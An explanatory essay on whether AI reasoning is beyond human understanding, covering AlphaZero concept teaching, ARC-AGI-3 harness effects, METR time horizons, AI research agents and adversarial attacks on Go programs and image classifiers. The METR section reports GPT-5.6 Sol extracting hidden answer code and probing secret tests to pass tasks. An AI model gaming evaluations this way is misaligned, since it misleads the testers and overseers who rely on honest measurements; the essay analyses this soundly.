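In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains how someone can be confident about a result without being able to predict the steps towards it. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you expect to arrive because your friend wants to get you there and knows the way. A reader's comment gives the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the temperature but not when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and on who is in the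 room. Engineers understand thermostats completely, so even a fully transparent device can take steps that you can't predict.

Failing to predict a move is also different from failing to understand it afterwards. Many people who can't solve a crossword clue see at once why the answer is right. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* similarly distinguishes two kinds of "cognitive uncontainability". In the weaker kind, an AI can do things that we didn't think of. In the stronger kind, we might not recognise its solution even if someone told us about it in advance, like a person in the 11th century looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner.

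Only the stronger kind of opacity would support the claim that AI is beyond us, and the air conditioner is not a very good example of it. People in the 11th century were presumably about as intelligent as we are, but they lacked the physics of gases and electricity, which a good teacher could have explained to some of them in a few years.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It won the second game with several moves that surprised expert commentators, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). The most famous was move 37. Part of AlphaGo had been trained to predict human moves, and a commentary on Google Arts & Culture reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a person choosing move 37 at only one in ten thousand.

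Move 37 was therefore nearly unpredictable, but people could make sense of it afterwards. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, at first didn't know what to make of it. After about ten seconds, he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. He saw this quickly only because he had already spent months with the program. Even then, he understood what the move was for, but not how the network had found it.

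AlphaGo had also given Lee's move 78 in the fourth game a one in ten thousand chance of being played. An interview published by the University of Toronto describes that move as the likely turning point of the game, the only one Lee won. If playing a strong move that the opponent did not expect proved superior intelligence, Lee and AlphaGo would each have proved more intelligent than the other in the same match.

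### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* still found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activity. The overlap is only partial. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper ones, compared with the 50% that guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no concept.

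Can people learn the ideas that are missing from human chess? Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find out. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, since the ideas that matter there are probably ones the program learned late in training. In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones and looked for a direction in the network's activity that separated them:

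v · z⁺ > v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the activity of the units at one step of the preferred continuation, z⁻ is their activity at the same step of a worse one, and v is the direction. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose two units have activities of 3 and 1 in the preferred continuation and 1 and 2 in the worse one. The direction (1, 0) fits because it gives 3 for the preferred continuation and only 1 for the worse one, while (0, 1) gives 1 and 2, so it does not fit. Among the directions that fit, the method chooses the one with the smallest total weight, which usually involves few units. The sign is reversed for some ideas, because the plan is to avoid something.

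Most directions found in this way are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice:

- Teachability: They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it did from random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
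- Novelty: They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the direction more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first solved four puzzles for each concept without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without an explanation in words or a name for the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

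| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 7 |

The article lists 15 puzzles for the fourth player in the final test, but the improvement it reports for that player fits 16. If 16 is right, the group's correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

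One of the puzzles shows what the players were learning. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to attack a knight, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour, which looks like a waste of time, weakened Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Chess players normally value a queen at nine points and those two pieces at six, so White would be losing if Black's king were not weakened. A player who had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept solved two of the four new ones after seeing AlphaZero's continuations.

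Club players know a name for everything in that plan. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in which ideas it applies to which positions, and that it puts less weight on the value of the pieces. The grandmasters called some of the moves "not natural" and hard to spot, but could usually see their point. This is good evidence that at least some of AlphaZero's opacity came from unfamiliar habits of play.

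The numbers are less impressive than the example. Suppose the lesson had no effect, all the puzzles were equally hard, and the 37 correct answers fell at random between the two tests. A difference of 11 or more would still occur in about one in 25 such studies. The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets without the lesson in between. The second set may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise both possibilities, though they think players at this level already look for strange moves routinely. They call the study a proof of concept.

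The grandmasters saw only ideas that another learner had already picked up from examples, so the study can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero uses. Many of the rejected ideas were probably worthless, but some may have been too complicated to teach this way. Even after the lesson, the players failed to solve 28 of the 52 new puzzles.

### A test for opacity

The experiment suggests how one could find out whether a system's reasoning is really beyond people:

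1. Give capable people full access to the system and the best available translation of what it does, in examples, diagrams or words.
2. Let them study it for as long as a serious student would study a difficult subject.
3. Test them on new cases. They could choose the system's answer from several, for example, or find a mistake that someone has planted in its reasoning.

If people can understand an AI's method after a good translation and long study, the opacity came from the format, as it did with the modular addition network. If they still can't, this is some evidence of a gap in ability.

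People's failure to understand an AI's reasoning is only some evidence of its superior intelligence, because the failure could have other causes. The reasoning may just be too long, in which case people should be able to follow any part they have time to read, as they can with the proof about Pythagorean triples. They may lack background knowledge, which someone could teach them. Or the translation may be bad. One way to check is to give the same material to another learner, as Schut and colleagues did with the earlier version of AlphaZero. But that student had the same design as its teacher, so examples it could learn from might still be badly suited to people.

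By this standard, nobody has shown that AlphaZero's chess is beyond human understanding. Scores did not rise on five of the concepts, but each was tested on only one player, with four new puzzles and limited time to study. That is far too little evidence to tell a gap in ability from a hard set of puzzles.

People could pass the test and still be worse than the system. A physics student can follow Newton's derivation of the planets' orbits without being able to discover it, and the four grandmasters would still lose to AlphaZero. A machine may therefore be much better than we are at finding ideas that we can understand once it has found them. That would support the performance claim, but people would have to fail the test to support Yampolskiy's claim that we are not smart enough to understand certain concepts.

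### Accepting an answer nobody can follow

People can have good reason to accept an answer that nobody has managed to put into understandable terms if someone has checked it independently.

Some answers are easier to check than others. A computer can check a proposed division of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second, by looking for a complete triple in either group. Checking that no division exists for 7,825 means going through the proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a second team rebuilt the proof in a more detailed form. The team then checked all one million cases with a formally verified program, which took 2,608 days of processor time. This doesn't establish that the formula given to the solver correctly expressed the original problem, but Heule and colleagues generated that formula with a 19-line program, which a person can read.

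Philosophers disagree about what kind of knowledge such a check provides. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) discusses the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 with a program that worked through 1,834 cases. Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the result relies on the observation that carefully written programs are reliable, so the theorem is known by experiment. Tyler Burge replied that the program carries out reasoning its programmers understand, and that trusting it is like trusting your memory of having proved an earlier step, which doesn't turn a proof into an experiment.

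Burge contrasts the program with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has been right often enough, we have good reason to believe the next claim, but Duede and Davey deny that this amounts to mathematical knowledge. They say the same of a neural network that has never misjudged a case. They think we can gain mathematical knowledge if someone adds a checker that works through proofs as a person would, even if the proof is too long to read and the network that found it is opaque.

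Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore the dispute about knowledge. A checker has a practical advantage over a track record because it tests the answer in question rather than earlier ones.

Where no check is possible, a track record may be enough, but it has to be long. A system that is wrong 1% of the time, independently in each case, has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting 300 answers right in a row. A perfect record of that length is therefore fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But a system that is wrong once in 500 answers would have the same record more than half the time, which matters a great deal if each mistake could kill someone.

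The new cases also have to resemble the old ones. AlphaGo had won three games in a row before Lee's move 78, and players have since beaten very strong Go programs by steering them into unusual positions. The passenger on the way to the airport also assumes that the driver wants to get there. A good record can support that assumption only when the driver has the same reasons to cooperate as before.

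Some answers can have neither a track record behind them nor reasoning that people can follow. A model that forecasts tomorrow's rain can build a track record within a year, because each forecast can be checked the next day. If the same model recommended a pension policy for the next forty years and nobody could follow its reasoning, its success with the weather would be no reason to adopt the policy.

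## What tests of people against machines show

A machine's track record shows only how often it is right, so researchers have to give people and machines the same work to find out whether people would do better. Recent comparisons seem to conflict. In 2026, AI models learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the people who had solved them, yet AI agents given six days and thousands of dollars failed to write a publishable research paper.

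### What makes a comparison fair

If a model scores 80 on an exam and a person scores 70, it matters whether both could use a search engine, how long each had, whether they got the same instructions, and who the person was. "Human level" might mean the level of the average adult, a volunteer who earns a few dollars per correct answer, or the best specialist in the world, and a model can easily score above the average adult but below the specialist.

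A test can be unfair even when people and machines take it under identical conditions. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applies an old distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is what someone knows or can do, and performance, which is what they show on a particular occasion. A singer with a cold performs badly without having lost the ability to sing. Firestone argues that when people and machines behave differently, researchers should check whether the difference lies in ability or in an obstacle to showing it. They can test the machine under human limits, test people under the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

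In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone tried the second approach with pictures that look like meaningless patterns to people but that image-recognition networks label as familiar objects with high confidence. Someone who can answer freely may say that such a picture shows nothing, but a network has to pick from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to pick from a few labels, they chose the network's label more often than chance would predict, which suggests that part of the apparent gap between people and networks came from the rules for answering.

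Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways in which people underrate language models. In the first, which they call auxiliary oversight, people overlook that something other than a lack of ability is holding a model back. In the second, mechanistic chauvinism, people dismiss a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because it differs from ours. Block warned against much the same mistake with his Martians. Millière and Rathkopf also recognise the opposite bias of seeing our own capacities in a model too readily.

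Defenders of a model could misuse the idea of auxiliary oversight to explain away any failure. The best safeguard is to remove the suspected obstacle, change nothing else, and see whether the failure disappears.

### Games without instructions

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players would need only a basic sense of objects, shapes, movement and purpose. Each game has several levels, and in the later ones the player must combine what they have learned so far.

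The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

*a* is the model's number of actions and *h* is the median number among the people who completed the level. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A model can get at most 115% on a level, and gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the fifth level has five times the weight of the first.

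Under these rules, the total depends on both which levels an agent finishes and how many actions it takes, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model solved 60% of the games. An agent that plays the first four of five levels at human speed but never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%, while one that finishes all five in twice as many actions as people scores 25%.

The human players were members of the public who were paid about $130 for 90 minutes at a testing centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people solved each one. The figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two of 14 solved one of the hardest. Since the baseline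 for each level includes only people who completed it, a score of 100% means matching a typical successful player, and an average participant would score well below that.

### One model, two scores

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got either 62.7% or 99.9% on the same set of private games, depending on the harness, which is the software around a model during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

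| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses old material when the conversation gets long. Without these features, the model has to work out again from its notes what it was trying to do. This may also explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. A model with no hidden reasoning may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

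The same thing had happened with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited the higher scores to keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history. The Decoder attributes Sol's official score of 7.8% to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it gives every company's model the same setup so that the scores are comparable.

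That is a good reason to use the Standard harness when comparing one model with another. For comparisons with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, because the participants kept their train of thought from one move to the next. It also passes the test for a real obstacle, because Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so an inability to work out the games cannot explain most of what it lost in the Standard harness.

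A harness can also make a model look better than it is. The foundation built one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so the score reflects only the skill of the people who solved them. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built. On a different game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The Duke team had developed its harness on a few of the games, so some of the skill was the team's. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, manages memory and contains no strategies for particular games.

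TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise from Sol's 7.8%.

### How Astra compares with people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now accepts that Astra has passed people in action efficiency, though it had expected people to keep that advantage even after machines could finish the games.

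The score counts only moves in the game as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each one. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $340 each, while human attempts cost about $13 each before bonuses. The score also ignores prior knowledge, which Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account, and a model's training may have included many similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for ARC's older puzzles although the prompt had not mentioned it. The designers kept most of the new games private and made them unlike the public ones to make such preparation less useful.

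By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. On the same list, a small DeepSeek model scored 94.5% on the original ARC puzzles but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can evidently be good at working out a rule from a few finished examples and still be bad at finding one by experiment.

The best models can therefore fairly be called smarter than most people at learning small, unfamiliar games, if smarter means needing fewer moves. That is a much stronger claim than anyone could have made at the start of 2026. But ARC Prize doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

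### How people and models learn the games

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the public games, and compared 144 successful attempts with the written records language models left while playing the same games in harnesses.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts with a rough description of a rule | 50.0% | 14.3% |
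| Successful attempts with an analogy from outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Rules recognised before they first took effect | 4.0% | 7.3% to 11.3% |
| Wrong conclusions about rules later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |

People and models differed most in how precisely they described the rules. In one game, a player said that an enemy was following their path, and planned a detour to lead it away. A model playing the same game recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five coordinates and worked out that a round trip took eight moves. Both kinds of description were good enough to win. People and models were otherwise rather alike. For example, both related the games to others they knew. One player took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one model compared a game to peg solitaire.

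This gives some support to the claim that AI is organised differently from people, since models seem to represent some rules more exactly than people do. But people were talking while they played, and speech usually leaves out detail that a written record would include. GPT-5.6 Sol also did much of the sorting, although people checked samples of its work and found few errors. Liu and colleagues compared descriptions only from successful attempts, so their results don't explain why other attempts failed.

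### How long a task a model can do

METR, the organisation that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR records how often a model succeeds at each and fits a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

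Here *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, because the formula gives 0.5 when *t* equals *h*. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses, the horizon measures human working time. A model with a horizon of eight hours might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person eight hours.

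Most employers would want a worker who succeeds more than half the time. If *h* is eight hours and β is 0.7, the model's chances look like this:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 1 hour | 89% |

The horizon at 80% reliability is therefore about two hours, a quarter of the horizon at 50%. METR found a similar gap in its first study of this kind in 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The curve in the example gives a horizon of only five minutes at 99%, but that figure is little more than a guess, because so few failures separate 98% from 99% that one badly written task could change the result.

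The estimates are uncertain even for well-behaved models. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, a horizon of 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a worse problem by cheating. METR (2026) found that on one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and on another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Its estimate depends on what one does with those attempts:

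| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's success rate can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the testers leave those five tasks out. Sol cheated on several of the longest tasks, which determine where the curve falls to 50%. Leaving them out removed so much information that the top of the range exceeds five years of full-time work.

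Copying an expected answer doesn't show that Sol can write the software, so counting the cheating as success would be wrong if the test is meant to measure that ability. But counting it as failure may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Finding a flaw in the testing software can also take considerable skill. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

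The horizon is useful for comparing models over time, but it doesn't directly compare a model's success rate with a person's. The human times normally come from people who finished the task, so a model that succeeds half the time at eight-hour tasks is less reliable than they were, though it may still be faster and cheaper. People who already know the software may need much less time than skilled newcomers, so a model's horizon would change if METR timed a different group.

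### Research without a right answer

METR's tasks and the ARC games have a definite end that a program can recognise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested work that has no such end. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out many steps on their own. One question was how to control the personas that language models take on. The other was how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data differ from its training data.

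Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments, and web access. The agents could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. Some of the original authors then graded the two resulting papers on the conference's six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all of the engineering without human help, except that the researchers fixed one bug in the harness. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors.

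The agents had much more trouble judging their results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested a few signals from inside a model, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed there. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents used less than half of their budget for the model.

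The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. These reviews identified many of the faults the human experts later named. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to change the experiments. In this case, a model could identify a problem and still fail to work out how to fix it, and a test of written criticism alone would not reveal that failure.

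The comparison is unequal in some ways. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and no human researcher attempted them in six days under the same conditions. The graders also knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Reviewers are inconsistent even with ordinary papers. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But these objections are not enough to explain such low scores. Lack of time is also a weak explanation, because the agents stopped exploring after a few hours and left most of their money unspent.

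A second test on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, produced nearly all the same failures, so a poor harness is probably not the whole explanation. Still, the study covers only two questions and two models, which their makers have since surpassed. It is evidence that those agents, in mid-2026, were worse than experienced researchers at deciding what a result showed and what to try next, but not that they were worse at every part of research. They may well have been faster than their graders at the engineering.

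### Why abilities are so uneven

Researchers call this kind of profile jagged because it combines very strong performance with failures at things people find similar or easy. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests this happens because reasoning models can automate work where they have enough background knowledge and where training can use an exact check of each answer. Software tests provide such a check for programs, but there is no exact check for whether a research question deserves another week of work.

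This fits Kirgis's results well but the later ARC results less well, because Astra learned private games that differ from the public ones. The foundation wrote in March that even the latest reasoning models had "limited ability to cover novel domains", but six months later that ability had clearly grown. Training may still explain where the remaining gaps are, but such gaps can close quickly.

Some failures persist even where a machine is far better than people and has practised more than anyone could in a lifetime. The best-known example is the game of Go.

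### A superhuman player that loses to a trick

KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps treating the ring as safe until it's too late to save it. A human player would normally notice the danger well before then.

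Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. The attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but ordinary amateurs beat the attacking program, which is otherwise a poor player. So even in a game with fixed rules, which player is better can depend on the opponent. One rating per player cannot represent these results, because the attacking program's rating would have to be both higher and lower than the amateurs'.

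The contest was unfair to KataGo in one respect, because the attacker trained on a very large number of games against a frozen copy that could not learn from its defeats. Nobody can do this to a human champion, who would become suspicious after a game or two. People might have similar weaknesses that an opponent could find if it could reset their memories and try millions of strategies. But KataGo's inability to learn during a match is still a disadvantage wherever opponents can study it.

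Developers have tried to fix the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions that show the trick, repeated training against new attackers, and a different kind of network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but the researchers then trained new attackers that still beat the defended programs, mostly with other versions of the ring.

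### Pictures that fool networks

Image-recognition networks have a similar weakness. Someone can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, but a network that had recognised the dog will now label it a cat with high confidence. Researchers call such pictures adversarial images.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a very simple network computes its "cat" score by multiplying each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. If someone moves every number by 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raises the score, the total goes up by:

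150,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 7.5

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.02. Real networks are more complicated, but a carefully chosen change can have the same kind of advantage over random noise.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested what the networks respond to. They made invisible changes to training pictures so that a network would misclassify them, and then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled; a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. In one version of the experiment, with ten kinds of object, the new network was right about 44% of the time. Guessing would have given 10%, and everything a person could see in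 the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer.

The new network must have learned from patterns that people don't notice, which occur both in the altered pictures and in ordinary photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that these patterns are real evidence of what a picture shows, but fragile, because a small change can remove or fake them.

### Missing understanding or a blind spot

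One could take these errors as proof that the machines never understood what they were doing. A player who understood what makes a group of stones safe would apply the idea to a ring, and anyone who knew what a cat was would look for ears and a tail. On this view, KataGo wins by using an enormous number of patterns that work in ordinary games, and the trick shows that it has learned nothing more general.

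Others compare the errors to optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after you have measured them, but we don't conclude that people don't understand length. People also can't tell pure yellow light from a suitable mixture of red and green, which is how a screen shows yellow, though an instrument can. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that some images designed to fool networks also led people to make more mistakes when they saw them for less than a tenth of a second.

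The comparison with illusions works better for the pictures than for Go. Ilyas's networks were using information that helps to identify objects, and the changes that fool them are invisible only to human eyes. The errors are therefore good evidence that the networks see differently from us, but weak evidence that they have learned nothing about cats. The errors also matter in practice, since someone could use them to get a forbidden picture past a filter.

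Someone who knows about an illusion can measure the lines with a ruler and act on the result, even though the lines still look unequal. KataGo can also check its initial evaluation by searching through possible continuations, but Wang and colleagues found that deeper search made the attack less successful without stopping it. Since new versions of the ring also beat the defended programs, the problem appears to be a general fault in how these networks evaluate such groups. KataGo seems to lack part of what a competent human player understands about capture. But if it understood nothing, it would be hard to explain its success in ordinary games, most of which contain positions it has never seen.

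If smarter means winning more often, KataGo is smarter than any person at Go as people normally play it, but not when it faces an amateur who knows about the ring.

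## Whether speed, memory and copies count as intelligence

When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it examined about 200 million positions a second, while a person considers a few at most. The program would almost certainly have lost at Kasparov's pace, which raises the question of whether it outthought him or just did more work in the same time. The same question applies to systems that store more than anyone could read or run as thousands of copies.

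### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing one. It is especially good at work that divides into parts.
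- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, and it need not be any faster than we are.

A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would do about 900 years of thinking in an eight-hour day. But a laboratory culture that takes a week to grow would still take a week, which would feel like 19,000 years to that mind.

An AI could outperform people by being faster, running as more copies or thinking better. If intelligence is the capacity to use information to reach goals, a system that reaches more goals before the deadline is more intelligent in practice, whichever of these advantages it has. The claim that an AI's thinking is beyond human understanding requires better thinking, because people could eventually follow a mind that was only faster.

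One way to separate quality from speed is to give the slower side more time. If a person with a month and a notebook finds the answer a machine found in a minute, the machine's advantage was speed or memory. If extra time doesn't help, its advantage is something else. Vernor Vinge asked in a 1993 essay whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Presumably it would not, so speed cannot always make up for quality.

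### Whether there is a better kind of thought

Some critics of the idea of superintelligence say that AI has better equipment than people do but no better kind of thought. They argue that fast processors, large memories and shared knowledge let a system do more of the reasoning people already do, much as a combine harvester cuts more wheat than a scythe.

The physicist David Deutsch gives a reason to believe this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood, roughly as follows:

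1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. People can follow the steps of any program, so the human brain is universal too.
3. Understanding an explanation is something a brain does by computing.
4. If another mind can understand something, a person can therefore understand it too, except for limits of speed and memory, which technology can relax.

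Deutsch has an answer to Vinge's question about the dog. He thinks people have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and he sees no further kind of mind that would surpass ours the way ours surpasses a dog's.

But some things that can be computed in principle would take far longer than a lifetime. Working out GPT-3's output by hand, at 5,500 years a word, would take 5.5 million years for a thousand-word answer. An old home computer, which might do about 10,000 multiplications a second, is also universal if someone keeps supplying it with storage. But it would take about 200 days per word, so nobody choosing a machine for a job would treat it as equal to a modern one.

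Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous, points out that a universal machine can imitate any other machine, but usually much more slowly, and suggests that it could well be much less intelligent for that reason. If intelligence means behaving in ways that suit the circumstances, timing is part of it. For example, driving intelligently requires working out how to brake soon enough to avoid a crash.

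Easwaran also raises the possibility that the intelligence is in the program the machine imitates, which is a problem for Deutsch's second step. Someone who carried out GPT-3's multiplications by hand could produce its answer without understanding a word of it, so being able to follow a program's steps is not the same as being able to understand what it works out.

Deutsch could reply that people can leave the routine steps to computers and grasp the explanation, and that explanations often get shorter as ideas improve. Teenagers now learn calculus, which took some of the best minds of the seventeenth century to invent. This is a good reply where a short explanation exists, but there may not always be one, as the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples suggests. If an explanation took 300 years to learn, no one would live long enough to understand it.

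Deutsch's argument gives some reason to doubt Yampolskiy's claim that people can never understand some concepts. It does not show that people and machines are equally smart now, because a person given a data centre's worth of extra memory to follow an idea would be a very different thinker from the people we compare with machines today.

### What copies can share

Whittle and Salvado quote Hinton's argument that digital systems can learn in a way people can't, by copying what they learn to each other. Ten thousand identical networks can each have their own experiences and immediately share what they learn, as if everyone knew something as soon as one person had learned it.

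Copies of a neural network can share what they learn because they have the same layout and the same weights. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in two copies. One copy trains on medical text, where raising the weight by 0.04 would reduce its errors, while the other trains on legal text, where the weight should stay as it is. Engineers average the two changes and raise the weight to 0.52 in both copies. When they do the same for every weight, each copy learns something from text it was not trained on. The method would not work for brains, because no connection in one person's brain corresponds exactly to a connection in another's.

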